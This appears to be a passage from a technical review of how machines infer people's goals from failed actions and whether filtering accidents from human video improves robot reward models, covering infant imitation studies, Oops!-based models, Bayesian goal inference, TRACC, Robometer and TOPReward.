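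The main finding has held up better than its explanation. Huang and colleagues report that when Bellagamba and Tomasello repeated the experiment in 1999, 18-month-olds performed the intended act in 72 per cent of trials after seeing failed attempts, while 12-month-olds seldom did.

A machine could use the same shortcut and infer a person's goal from what the objects are for. This would often work, as with a loop and a prong, but it would fail with a blowtorch and a wine bottle, because their usual uses don't suggest what someone would do with them together.

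Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998), in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, studied a situation closer to the problem of filtering accidents out of a demonstration. Twenty infants watched an adult perform two-step actions that made something interesting happen. She marked some actions as deliberate by saying "There!" and others as accidental by saying "Woops!". The infants copied almost twice as many deliberate actions as accidental ones.

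A later test battery, *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, includes a version of this task. The experimenter flaps the top of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!" A flap opens to show a fish. To pass, a child must press the button without flapping the top. Both movements come before the fish appears, so a learner that used only the order of events might copy both.

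The adult told the infants which action was accidental by saying "Woops!", a cue that a detector usually lacks. The infants may have avoided whatever action went with that word, without understanding what she intended. A woman who drops a cake may well shout, but a network that receives only video frames doesn't receive the sound.

### A model trained on failure

In *Learning Goals from Failure*, Epstein and Vondrick tried to get a network to represent goals without goal labels. They trained it on *Oops!* videos, using only the marked onsets and a puzzle made from the videos.

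The program cuts a video into one-second clips of 16 frames each. A convolutional network, which detects patterns in space and time, summarises the motion in each clip as 512 numbers. A transformer then revises each summary using the others. Epstein and Vondrick call the sequence of revised summaries a trajectory, with one point per clip. In the kitchen video, the woman trips at second 6 of 10, so the last four of the ten points cover the fall and its aftermath.

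Training reduces two losses, or penalties for error. The failure loss penalises the network for misjudging whether a clip comes before, across or after the onset. Rarer labels count for more, so the network can't do well by ignoring the transitional clips. The consistency loss penalises it for failing to notice that a sequence has been spoiled. About a quarter of the training sequences are spoiled by cutting them in two and then either swapping the parts (30 per cent of the time) or replacing one part with footage from another video. The total is

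L = L(failure) + 0.5 L(consistency).

The model classified 77.9 per cent of clips correctly, compared with 64.0 per cent for the fine-tuned Kinetics network and 59.4 per cent for a convolutional network without the transformer. A later paper's comparison implies 70.3 per cent for the same model. The transformer helped much less with timing. Localization accuracy rose from 68.7 to 72.4 per cent with a tolerance of one second, and from 39.8 to 39.9 per cent with a tolerance of a quarter of a second.

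Part of the classification score may have nothing to do with intention, because the transformer also receives each clip's position in the sequence. Guessing from position alone might score around 70 per cent. Testing a version given only the positions, without images, would show how much of the score position explains.

### Reading goals out of the features

To get goals to compare the trajectory with, Epstein and Vondrick asked Mechanical Turk workers what the goal was and what went wrong in 4,675 training videos and 3,404 test videos. Software reduced each answer to a subject, a verb and an object, such as "athlete wins game" for a goal or "man spills groceries" for a failure. The workers had watched the whole clip but didn't know the people in it, so these goals are informed guesses.

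The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple linear decoder to predict the three words from its features. For footage before the onset, the right answer was the goal. For footage after it, the right answer was what went wrong. The table shows how often the right answer came first or in the top five, in per cent:

| Features | Single words, first | Single words, top five | All three words, first | All three words, top five |
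|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.4 | 51.3 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Kinetics network | 30.0 | 63.2 | 2.1 | 16.5 |
| Convolutional network trained on onsets | 33.5 | 60.3 | 2.9 | 13.9 |
| Epstein and Vondrick's model | 36.3 | 62.3 | 3.3 | 14.4 |

The model scores highest on both top-1 measures, but its lead is small. It gets all three words right 3.3 per cent of the time, 1.2 points more than the Kinetics network, and its top-5 accuracy is slightly lower than that network's. Random features do surprisingly well on single words, with higher top-1 accuracy than the Kinetics network, so a decoder can evidently get much of its score by guessing common words.

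These scores also do not measure goals alone, because half of the predictions describe what went wrong. The decoder generates its description of the goal from footage recorded before the failure, so it could describe a skateboarder's goal by recognising skateboarding, which an ordinary action classifier can do.

Epstein and Vondrick say their results show that failures are crucial for learning about goals. To test this properly, they would have to train the same transformer on successes alone. The Kinetics network they used for comparison differs in both design and training videos, so either could explain the difference in results.

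### Auto-correction

Their most original experiment starts from the failed part of the video. If the model has learned what separates intended from unintended action, it may be able to turn a failure into the success the person wanted. They call this "action auto-correct", after the feature in word processors.

The method changes the clip summaries that go into the transformer, leaving the pixels alone. In the kitchen video, it would keep the summaries of the woman walking and adjust those of her on the floor until the model classified them as intentional. If φ stands for the original summaries and φ′ for the adjusted ones, the adjustment tries to reduce

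J = max(0, C(φ′) − C(φ)) + 2 Σ F(φ′).

F is the failure loss, calculated as if "intentional" were the right label for every clip. C is the consistency loss, so the max term adds a penalty only if the new sequence hangs together less well than the old one. At each step, the program works out whether raising or lowering each number would reduce J, and moves the number by 0.03 in that direction:

φ′ ← φ′ − 0.03 sign(∇J).

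Suppose a number starts at 0.40 and lowering it reduces J. It goes to 0.37, then 0.34, and so on, until the model's verdict changes or 25 steps have passed, so no number can move by more than 0.75.

The researchers ran the frozen decoder on the accident footage before and after correction. After correction, the labelled goal appeared in the top five only 1.6 percentage points more often, and the description of what went wrong appeared 3.3 points less often. Applying the same procedure to Kinetics features raised the goal's score by 0.4 points, and extending the earlier path in a straight line raised it by 0.6.

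The paper also reports that the right goal rose by 15.8 million places in the decoder's ranking. The vocabulary has 3,615 words. If these were split evenly among subjects, verbs and objects, there would be about 1.7 billion possible combinations, so this rise would cover only about 1 per cent of the list.

### Do the corrected features contain the goal?

Elsewhere in machine learning, researchers use this procedure to attack classifiers. Tiny changes to a photograph of a dog can make a network label it a cat, even though people still see a dog. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Epstein and Vondrick accept the comparison and write that "goals are the adversarial examples of failed action". But changing an input so that a classifier gives it a new label doesn't generally make that label correct.

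The *Oops!* labels add to the problem because they mark only the lead-up to an accident as intentional. The easiest way to make the floor footage look intentional may be to make it resemble the woman walking with the cake still in her hands. The classifier has had little chance to learn what it looks like when a cake reaches the table safely.

The improvement in the decoder's answers could also come from its training. It learned to describe goals for footage before an accident and failures for footage after one. Any change that made the features of failure footage more like those of footage before an accident should therefore make it switch from describing failures to describing goals. It might then output "man rides bike" more often and "man falls" less often across all videos, and match the correct goal slightly more often by chance.

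Some evidence, however, suggests that correction does more than repeat the last moment before the accident. It beat the straight-line method, which Epstein and Vondrick say did better than reusing that moment. Some of the corrected features also resembled clips of successful actions in Kinetics, which the model had never trained on. A shift towards typical goal phrases could still explain the decoder's small gain.

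Scoring each corrected video against the goals of other videos as well as its own would help to settle this. If correcting the kitchen clip raised the score for "ride bike" as much as for "carry cake", the method would have found what intended action generally looks like, not what this woman wanted. Without this control, the claim that the corrected features encode the goal is plausible but weakly supported.

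### Choosing from a list of goals

*Tragedy Plus Time* simplifies the problem by having a program choose the goal from a fixed list. Its dataset, W-Oops, has about 2,100 *Oops!* videos, each labelled with one or more of 44 goals and 30 accidents. The researchers built the categories from the workers' sentences, merging similar ones, so jumping over a fence and jumping over a chair both became "jump over obstacle". They dropped any category with fewer than 15 videos.

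They also checked every label by hand, and the checker could discard a video if its goal was ambiguous. This makes the labels cleaner, but it removes the videos whose goals are hardest to recover.

The program trains on these whole-video labels alone. A recurrent network processes the clips forwards and backwards. Two attention modules then weight each clip from 0 to 1, one by its relevance to the goal and the other by its relevance to the accident. For each category, the program averages the top third of the clip scores. In the kitchen video, the label "carry cake" should therefore lead to higher weights for the walk, and a label such as "fall down" should lead to higher weights for the last few seconds.

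Without one rule that discourages overlap and another that sets the order, the program's attention for the goal and for the accident tends to cover the same footage. The order rule puts the centre of the goal's attention earlier than the centre of the accident's, by about a tenth of the video's length. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score for locating the right stretch of video for goals rose from 21.2 with the labels alone to 30.1 with the order rule and 35.0 with both rules. For accidents, it rose from 17.4 to 19.0 and then 26.0. Much of the improvement for goals thus came from the order rule's built-in assumption that goals come first in fail videos.

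The program had a mean average precision of 52.6 at naming the goal, compared with 2.7 for chance and 50.2 for the best competing method. It scored 41.1 at naming the accident, compared with 3.3 for chance. Goals may be easier to name because they often match a visible activity or object, so "ride bike" is a good guess if there is a bicycle in the picture.

Separating the two parts of the video also improved written descriptions. The researchers trained one captioning program on whole videos and two others on the separate parts, then joined those two programs' sentences with "but". The joined captions scored 33.9 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, compared with 29.8 for the single program's captions. Two other measures rose by only 0.3 points.

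### Planners that can fail

All these programs learn to associate footage with goals. Another approach is to infer which goal best explains what the person did, allowing that they may have planned badly. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) developed such a method for simple simulated worlds.

They assume that an agent looks only a limited distance ahead. It searches for a plan until its search budget runs out, follows the most promising partial plan it has found, and then plans again. Both the budget and the search are random, though the search favours steps that seem likely to lead efficiently to the goal. Such an agent can make a bad choice early and discover too late that it can no longer reach its goal.

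The observer works backwards from what the agent does. If g is a goal and o the observations so far, its probability is

P(g|o) ∝ P(g) Σ Π P(o′|s′) P(s′|s, a) P(a|s, p) P(p|s, p₋, g).

P(g) is the goal's probability before anything happens. The product runs over the time steps and multiplies together the chances that:

- the agent forms plan p, given the situation s, its previous plan p₋ and its goal;
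- it takes action a, given the plan;
- the action leads to situation s′;
- the observer sees o′ in that situation.

The sum covers all the plans, actions and situations that the observer can't see directly. There are far too many to add up, so the program keeps a sample of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It extends them as new observations arrive and gives more weight to those that predicted what happened.

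One of the test worlds is a maze with locked doors, keys that work only once, and three gems. In one run, an agent wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door. It picks up a key and uses it on the nearest of these doors, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first. It can no longer reach the gem. Here is a simplified version with invented probabilities for each action under each goal:

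| What the agent does | If it wants blue | If it wants red | If it wants yellow | Probability of blue so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the first key | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Walks past the door to the red gem | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 48% |
| Unlocks the first door to the blue gem | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 95% |

The agent never gets a gem, but its last mistake is the best evidence of which one it wanted. A perfect planner that wanted the blue gem would have collected the other keys first. A method that assumed perfect planning would therefore give this mistake zero probability under that goal and rule out the blue gem, even though the agent wanted it.

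Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their program's guesses with those of eight people who watched ten runs, six of which were inefficient or failed. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a standard method that treats errors as random noise in the agent's actions. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, particularly for failures that the agent couldn't undo.

On larger sets of runs, they measured how often the program ranked the right goal first after three-quarters of a run. They compared it with the standard method and with a version of that method that knew in advance which situations the agent would visit:

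| World | Possible goals | Erring planner | Standard method | Standard method with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The standard method did badly in the three larger worlds mainly because it couldn't finish its calculations. When given advance knowledge, it beat the erring planner in all four worlds. The erring planner's advantage in this test was therefore mostly practical. It took 0.86 seconds per step in the gem world, compared with 154 seconds for the standard method.

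The imperfect runs in this test also came from the same planning model that the program assumed, which made the goals easier to infer. On runs by five people, the program ranked the right goal first 79 per cent of the time with the gems and 73 per cent with the blocks.

### From a maze to a kitchen

This approach complements the detectors trained on *Oops!*, which respond to loss of control, because a model of an erring planner can explain the actions of someone who moves smoothly but chooses badly. It covers only some mistakes, though. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' agents err because they don't look far enough ahead. A person who walks to a closed café falsely believes it is open, and the observer would need to model that belief too.

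The formula also shows how to treat a trip. If the woman has a 10 per cent chance of falling whatever her goal in the kitchen, the fall multiplies every goal's score by 0.1, and this factor cancels when the scores are scaled to add up to 1. The fall therefore doesn't change the probability that she was heading for the table. The evidence about her goal comes from her walk before the fall and from what she does next.

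Applying the method to real video would take much more work. The program receives a list of possible goals, exact facts about the world, such as which keys the agent holds, and rules for what each action does. In the experiments, those rules involved no chance, so no action failed by accident. A video of a kitchen comes with none of this information. A video-language model could perhaps suggest possible goals and describe the scene, but as of October 2026 even the best of these models were poor at judging intentions.

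Among newer methods, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) and *Track-and-Complete* (2026) also infer goals from behaviour that falls short of them.

### When a failure fits more than one goal

No method can determine which of two goals a person had if the footage is equally likely under both. Suppose that the door to the garden is just beyond the kitchen table. The woman may be taking the cake to the table or outside to her guests. Her first six seconds and her fall would look the same in both cases. If there was a 70 per cent chance that she was going to the table before the video began, there is still a 70 per cent chance at the end. A program that reported 99 per cent confidence in either destination would be overconfident, even if its answer turned out to be right.

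More footage helps only if it shows something that differs between the goals, such as a glance at the garden door or a table set for tea. If she saved the cake and carried on, her next few steps would probably show which goal she had.

Repeated attempts can help too, especially if they fail in different ways. Take Meltzoff's loop and prong, and suppose that the adult might be trying to hang the loop on the prong, or to drop it on a spot to the left or to the right. With invented probabilities, the calculation goes like this:

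| Where the loop falls | If aiming for the prong | If aiming left | If aiming right | Probability of the prong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the left | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 25% |
| To the right | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Below the prong | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 77% |

After one attempt, the best guess is that he meant to drop the loop on the left. The prong becomes clearly the most likely target only after the third miss. Meltzoff's children saw three attempts with each toy, whereas a typical *Oops!* clip lasts less than eight seconds and shows one accident. A learner that sees a single miss has much less evidence of the intended goal than those children had.

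Sometimes it is unclear whether the person was trying at all. *Unwilling or unable?*, a study of how dogs react to human intentions, points out that failed attempts, accidents, impossible tasks and deliberately unsuccessful attempts can all have the same outcome. In Meltzoff's own experiment, for example, the adult was acting, as a footnote explains, and his real aim was to look as if he were trying to pull the dumbbell apart. The children inferred the goal he was pretending to have, and nothing in his movements was meant to reveal the real one.

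## Does separating intended from unintended footage improve what is learned?

Idrees and Choi have run the closest test so far of whether detecting accidents and inferring goals helps a machine learn better. Their method, TRACC (Track-and-Complete), imitates the useful part of a failed human video and then pursues the person's intended goal. They tried it on six *Oops!* clips, in which people fail to jump onto a box, walk along a log, kick a target, kick a football into a goal, do a backflip and do a handstand.

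### Finishing what the person started

TRACC handles one video at a time:

1. Software reconstructs the person's movement in three dimensions and converts it into movements for a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5 receives frames from the video. It describes the intended outcome, writes three candidate reward functions for it and proposes a time window for the "point of no return", the last moment at which copying the person is still useful.
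3. The humanoid learns to imitate the reconstructed movement.
4. It trains briefly with each candidate reward. The researchers keep the reward that gives the highest success rate and train the humanoid on it for longer.

In the longer training, each practice run draws a release time τ at random from GPT-5's window. The reward at each moment is

r = r_task + λ r_track.

Here r_task comes from the function GPT-5 wrote, and r_track measures how closely the humanoid matches the person's pose, joint speeds, hands and feet, and overall position. Each of these has an error e, and r_track is a weighted average of terms of the form exp(−k e), so a perfect match scores 1. The multiplier λ starts at 0.5, then falls steadily to zero over the last tenth of the time before τ and stays at zero.

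Suppose TRACC were applied to the kitchen clip with a release time of 6 seconds, when the woman trips. λ would be 0.5 until second 5.4, 0.25 at second 5.7 and zero from second 6. If the humanoid had a task reward of 0.6 and a tracking reward of 0.8 at second 5.7, its total reward would be 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. From second 6, it would earn no reward for copying her fall and would no longer receive her movements as input, so it would have to find its own way to the table.

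The table shows how often the humanoid succeeded, in per cent:

| Task | Task reward alone | Imitation, then the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Kick a football into a goal | 0 | 100 |
| Walk along a log | 0 | 100 |
| Kick a target | 0 | 99.3 |
| Jump onto a box | 0 | 75.8 |
| Do a handstand | 0 | 56.3 |
| Do a backflip | 0 | 41.7 |

With the task reward alone, the humanoid stayed stable in almost every run but never performed the requested action. The backflip reward helps explain why, since turning upside down accounts for only 0.05 of its total weight of 1. A humanoid could earn up to 0.95 without flipping, by hopping backwards and standing still in the landing area. GPT-5 had identified the goal but written a poor reward for it. Copying the start of the person's flip compensated for this by getting the humanoid upside down, so it only had to learn the landing.

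### When copying starts to hurt

After training, Idrees and Choi measured how each humanoid's success depended on when the copying stopped, using release times spread over the whole video.

In the box jump, copying the person's approach and crouch prepared the humanoid for take-off, and letting it stop copying partway through the video worked. Later releases sharply reduced success because the humanoid was already following the person into the failure. In the target kick, success stayed high even when the release came well after GPT-5's window. The humanoid could recover after copying the beginning of a fall, but not after copying too much of it.

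The handstand result was the most surprising. GPT-5 put the point of no return at 2.5 to 2.8 seconds, near the first visible sign of failure, but success was highest when the humanoid copied the clip until about 6.7 seconds. By then it was upside down on its hands and only had to steady itself. Cutting the clip at the first sign of failure would have removed almost four seconds of useful movement.

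The best place to cut footage therefore depends on its use. Cutting early is still safer for a progress estimator, which treats the last frame as the goal. A robot that imitates the movement and gets its goal from elsewhere may do better with a later cut, but an onset label can't show how much later.

These curves are only indirect evidence that copying a failure does harm. The humanoids had practised with release times inside GPT-5's window, so a late release also put them in an unfamiliar situation. The paper doesn't include a more direct test, which would compare a humanoid trained to imitate the entire failed video with one trained to imitate it only up to the point of no return.

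### Why six successes don't settle it

The 0 per cent scores show that imitation helped, but not that separating the intended part from the accident did, because the opening of a successful video might have helped just as much. The tests with different release times are more relevant to separation, despite their flaws.

Idrees and Choi also chose videos that had a useful beginning and a goal the simulated humanoid could reach. They trained a separate humanoid for each task, and the simulation supplied information such as the ball's position. None of the tests used a real robot.

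They wrote the success criteria by hand to avoid having GPT-5 evaluate its own work. For example, walking along the log meant covering at least a metre without falling, and a handstand had to last half a second. This was sensible for the final scores, but the success rate also decided which of GPT-5's three rewards to keep, so human knowledge of the goal apparently affected the training too. A system learning from thousands of unlabelled videos wouldn't have hand-written criteria for choosing between rewards.

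TRACC is good evidence that a failed attempt can contain movement worth keeping. It doesn't test whether an accident detector improves a reward learned from a large video collection, because it uses no such detector and GPT-5 writes the rewards.

### Earlier uses of failed demonstrations

Roboticists were learning from failures long before TRACC, but they relied on people to say which attempts had failed and, often, how. In *Donut as I Do* (2011), Grollman and Billard used demonstrations by people who tried a task and failed. According to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), someone had to label these attempts as failures and mark whether each one overshot or undershot the goal.

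Attempts sorted this way show that the right movement lies somewhere between them, as do the misses on either side of Meltzoff's prong. A single cake on the floor doesn't narrow down the goal in this way.

Shiarlis and colleagues (2016) combined labelled failures with labelled successes in inverse reinforcement learning. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features,

R = Σ w_k φ_k,

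where φ_k might be the number of cakes dropped. As the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, the method looks for behaviour whose features resemble those of the successes and differ from those of the failures. It first concentrates on finding good weights for the successes and then turns to the failures.

If nobody in the successful crossings drops a cake or waves at the camera, the successes alone don't show which of these the robot should avoid. Adding failed crossings that contain dropped cakes but no waving lets the method push the robot away from dropping cakes. But somebody must first list "cake on the floor" as a feature and provide a way to detect it, which is much of the difficulty with raw video.

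The 2019 paper on suboptimal demonstrations instead learns from rankings. It fits a reward function that gives better attempts higher totals. A common way to do this is to set the probability that attempt B is better than attempt A to

P(B better than A) = exp(R_B) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)],

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two attempts. Training then makes the observed rankings more probable.

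Suppose three people carry cakes towards a table 5 metres away and drop them after 1, 2 and 4 metres, and someone ranks these attempts from worst to best. A reward that rises with distance fits that ranking and also gives the highest score to reaching the table, which nobody did. Failures can therefore point to a goal that is missing from the data. But whoever ranks the attempts has to know that the table was the goal, and a reward for walking a long way would fit these three attempts equally well.

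The same paper describes methods that need no labels and tolerate a few bad demonstrations, provided most demonstrations are by experts. These methods might suit ordinary footage, where accidents are rare, but in a collection of fail videos they could treat the successes as anomalies.

### Reward models that learn from robot failures

By 2026, researchers were training reward models on robot failures at a much larger scale. For their model Robometer, Liang and colleagues collected more than a million recordings. About 140,000 of these come from collections that mix successful and failed attempts, all by real or simulated robots. They used the 37,030 clips from Epic-Kitchens, a collection of videos of people in kitchens, only to compare recordings, because the clips' descriptions and end times are too unreliable for progress scores.

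The researchers trained versions of the model with and without failures. They measured how well each version ranked attempts at the same task, on a scale where 1 means that every pair is in the right order and 0 means that as many pairs are wrong as right. They also measured how much higher the final reward was for successes than for failures:

| Training | Ranking, simulation | Reward gap, simulation | Ranking, unfamiliar real scenes | Reward gap, unfamiliar real scenes |
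|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress scores only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Assuming no ties, the scores for the real scenes mean that the first version ordered about 66 per cent of pairs correctly and the last about 82 per cent. The correlation with frame order on successful videos barely changed in those scenes (0.93, 0.95 and 0.94), so that popular measure reflected almost none of the improvement.

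In the simulated test, robots also learned two new tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, faster with the reward trained on failures than with either of the others. This is the clearest evidence that footage of failures can improve both a reward and the behaviour learned from it. However, the researchers added 1,929 failed attempts to 1,709 successes, which more than doubled the data. A comparison that added 1,929 successes instead would have shown how much of the gain came from the failures rather than from the extra data.

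Tian and colleagues improved a reward model based on GPT-5 without retraining it, by putting examples of bad robot behaviour in its prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference, but adding videos improved the model's rankings by about 8 per cent on simple tasks, such as picking up and placing objects. For pouring and using tools, the model also needed moment-by-moment scores for the bad examples, which brought a gain of about 10 per cent. The examples came from the same kinds of task as the test, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks could be smaller.

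They also consider the objection that models trained on web data have already seen plenty of accidents. They reply that such footage is a poor substitute for robot failures that people have judged, and their results fit this view. But those results don't show what human accident videos could contribute if they were labelled with what the person was trying to do and the moment each failure begins.

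### The corn in the dish rack

One of Robometer's tests shows a real robot learning to repeat an accident that had been rewarded as a success. The robot had to put a piece of corn into a pot and then put the lid on. Before the extra training, it tended to drop the corn near the pot. RoboReward, a rival reward model, often scored this 5 out of 5, and the robot moved on to the lid as if the first step had succeeded. After training on these rewards, the robot often dropped the corn into various parts of the dish rack that held the pot.

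In the harder task, the robot's success rate stayed at 20 per cent without Robometer and rose to 70 per cent when it was trained with Robometer. In an easier task, moving a bowl from the rack to the table, Robometer raised success from 20 to 85 per cent and RoboReward raised it to 55 per cent. In that task, RoboReward correctly detected 6 successes and produced 45 false positives, while Robometer correctly detected 18 successes and produced no false positives.

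The robot produced the accidents itself, without needing to see one on video, and the reward model failed to detect them. A clean set of training videos wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since a reward model also has to give low scores to failures that occur later.

Liang and colleagues tested failure detection on 100 attempts by a real robot, 30 successful and 70 failed. Robometer flags a failure when its progress score falls clearly over a short stretch of video. Across seven tasks, it caught on average 77 per cent of the failures and wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the successes. RoboReward caught 69 per cent of the failures and wrongly flagged 37 per cent of the successes.

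These rates are more trustworthy than the paper's F1 scores, which are 0.81 for Robometer and 0.74 for RoboReward. In the same table, a baseline that never flagged a failure has an F1 of 0.48, which would be zero if F1 measured how well a method finds failures.

TOPReward, by Chen and colleagues, needs no training on robot failures. It gives a video-language model the footage so far and a statement that the robot completes a certain task, then uses the probability the model assigns to the answer "True" as the reward. To detect success, it combines several such probabilities. On 279 robot attempts, 150 successful and 129 failed, it had a ROC-AUC of 0.965, meaning that a randomly chosen success would score higher than a randomly chosen failure 96.5 per cent of the time. Robometer scored 0.930 on the same attempts.

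The result is impressive, but TOPReward needs a correct description of the task. On successful videos, the average log probability was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one, equivalent to probabilities of about 19 per cent and less than 1 per cent. Anyone using it on fail videos would first have to infer the goal, which was hard even for the methods designed to do so.

### Does removing bad footage help a robot?

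Another of Robometer's tests is closer to filtering. Liang and colleagues cut 50 recordings of a two-armed robot into 615 pieces and used several methods to select the best 100 for each task. They then trained robots on the selected pieces for two tasks, stirring a pot and opening a drawer. Robots trained on the pieces selected with Robometer succeeded 4.5 times as often, on average, as those trained on pieces selected with the best other method.

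The researchers attribute the rival methods' poor results to the failed and partly successful recordings those methods selected. A smaller test supports this. Each of its two tasks had three successful recordings, two partly successful and two failed. The five recordings chosen per task using Robometer's progress score included no failures, while every rival method chose one or two. However, some rivals also selected footage of unrelated tasks for the robots' training, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the failures did by themselves.

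Chen and colleagues tried reducing the influence of unhelpful moments instead of removing them. They collected 50 possibly imperfect robot demonstrations for each of six tasks and weighted each step by

weight = min{exp[0.2 (r_now − r_before)], 2},

where r is the logarithm of TOPReward's probability. If r rises from −5 to −3, the weight is about 1.5. If the robot drops the object and r goes back to −5, the weight is about 0.67, so the robot still learns from the drop, but less.

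Weighting improved the results on all six tasks. If partly completed attempts count as fractions, the robots completed 40.7 of 60 attempts with the weights and 28.7 without them. Each task had only ten attempts, but the consistent improvement is encouraging. A control that assigned the same weights to random steps would show whether TOPReward was picking out the right moments.

### Human footage, but not human accidents

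All of these reward-model tests use robot failures. When researchers filter human video for robots, they mostly remove clips for reasons other than failure. For example, *Do as I Do* (2026) takes hand movements from internet videos. Of 187 candidate clips, it rejects 41 because the hand or object leaves the picture, 29 because nothing happens or the activity runs across a cut, and 10 for other reasons. The remaining 107 make up about 5 per cent of the original data.

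*OSCAR* (2026) filters human and robot videos by length, camera movement, amount of action and how much of the moving body is visible. A clear, steady clip of somebody dropping a cup could pass all four checks.

*Imitating What Works* (2026) measures whether filtering human video improves a robot's behaviour. It tracks how objects move in the videos and simulates a robot trying to reproduce each movement with different grasps. It discards any movement for which every grasp fails. For one tracking program, this removed 3 to 6 of the 50 movements for each task. Without the filter, tracking errors made the robot perform worse.

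So a fairly small share of bad examples can do noticeable harm. But the filter checks whether a robot can reproduce a movement, not whether the person intended it. A clip of someone accidentally knocking over a cup stays in if the robot could copy the movement.

In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined human video with training on failures. Their world model predicts the video that would follow from a robot's actions. They trained it on about 83,000 recordings of people handling objects and 45,000 of robots. They then altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by closing the gripper at the wrong time, and rewarded predictions that followed the altered actions and looked physically plausible.

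Adding human footage to the robot footage improved the predictions by 3.5 decibels on a standard measure of similarity to real video. The later training on failures added only 0.2 decibels. The human footage showed how people handle objects, and the failures came from altered robot actions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can learn about failure from human accidents.

The makers of artificial failures know what should have happened, but the recordings still need checking. *DenseReward* (2026) simulates robots that drop objects, collide with things, miss their grasp or recover from a failed attempt. Because a disturbance doesn't always cause the intended failure, software checks each recording. For example, it accepts a dropped object only if the robot was holding it securely beforehand. *FailureGen* (2026) generates failure videos with world models and labels what each one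 shows, which may differ from what its makers requested. Checks removed about a tenth of the videos.

| Work | Footage | Failures | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idrees and Choi | Six human videos | Real human accidents | A simulated humanoid's success |
| Liang and colleagues | Mostly robots, some people | Real and simulated robot failures | Reward rankings and robot learning |
| Tian and colleagues | Robots | Real robot failures | Reward rankings |
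| Chen and colleagues | Robots | Unhelpful steps in demonstrations | Real robots' success |
| *Imitating What Works* | People | Faulty tracking of objects | Robots' success |
| Tu and colleagues | People and robots | Altered robot actions | Video prediction |

### The missing comparison

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes accidents from human video, trains a reward on the rest and measures whether the reward gets better. The necessary parts exist. A researcher could take ordinary videos of people carrying, pouring and stacking things, add accidents with known goals and onsets, and train the same reward model on four versions of the collection:

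- all the footage;
- the footage without the accidents that people marked;
- the footage without whatever an automatic detector flagged;
- the footage with the same amount removed at random as the detector removed.

The second version would show how much perfect separation helps, and the third how much of that benefit remains when the detector makes errors. The random version is needed because filtering also shrinks the collection. If the detector's version did no better than the random one, the detector's choice of clips would have added nothing. Further versions could cut clips at the onset or use the accidents as negative examples.

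The researcher should repeat the test with different shares of accidents, such as 2, 10 and 50 per cent. In the kitchen example, one accident among a hundred clips was enough to give the floor a high score. If real reward models behave this way, even a small share of accidents could matter; otherwise, filtering may be unnecessary until accidents are common.

Each reward model should then score new pairs of videos, each pair showing a success and an accident in the same task. Robots should also train on each reward, with their success judged by a separate rule. Real-robot tests like those above often use only 10 or 20 attempts per task, which is too few to detect a modest benefit. A four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 50 to 60 per cent would require about 390 attempts per reward, so most of this work would have to happen in simulation.

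Some of the tasks should involve throwing or jumping, because a detector that wrongly flags these movements as unintentional could improve the reward for pouring but worsen the reward for throwing.
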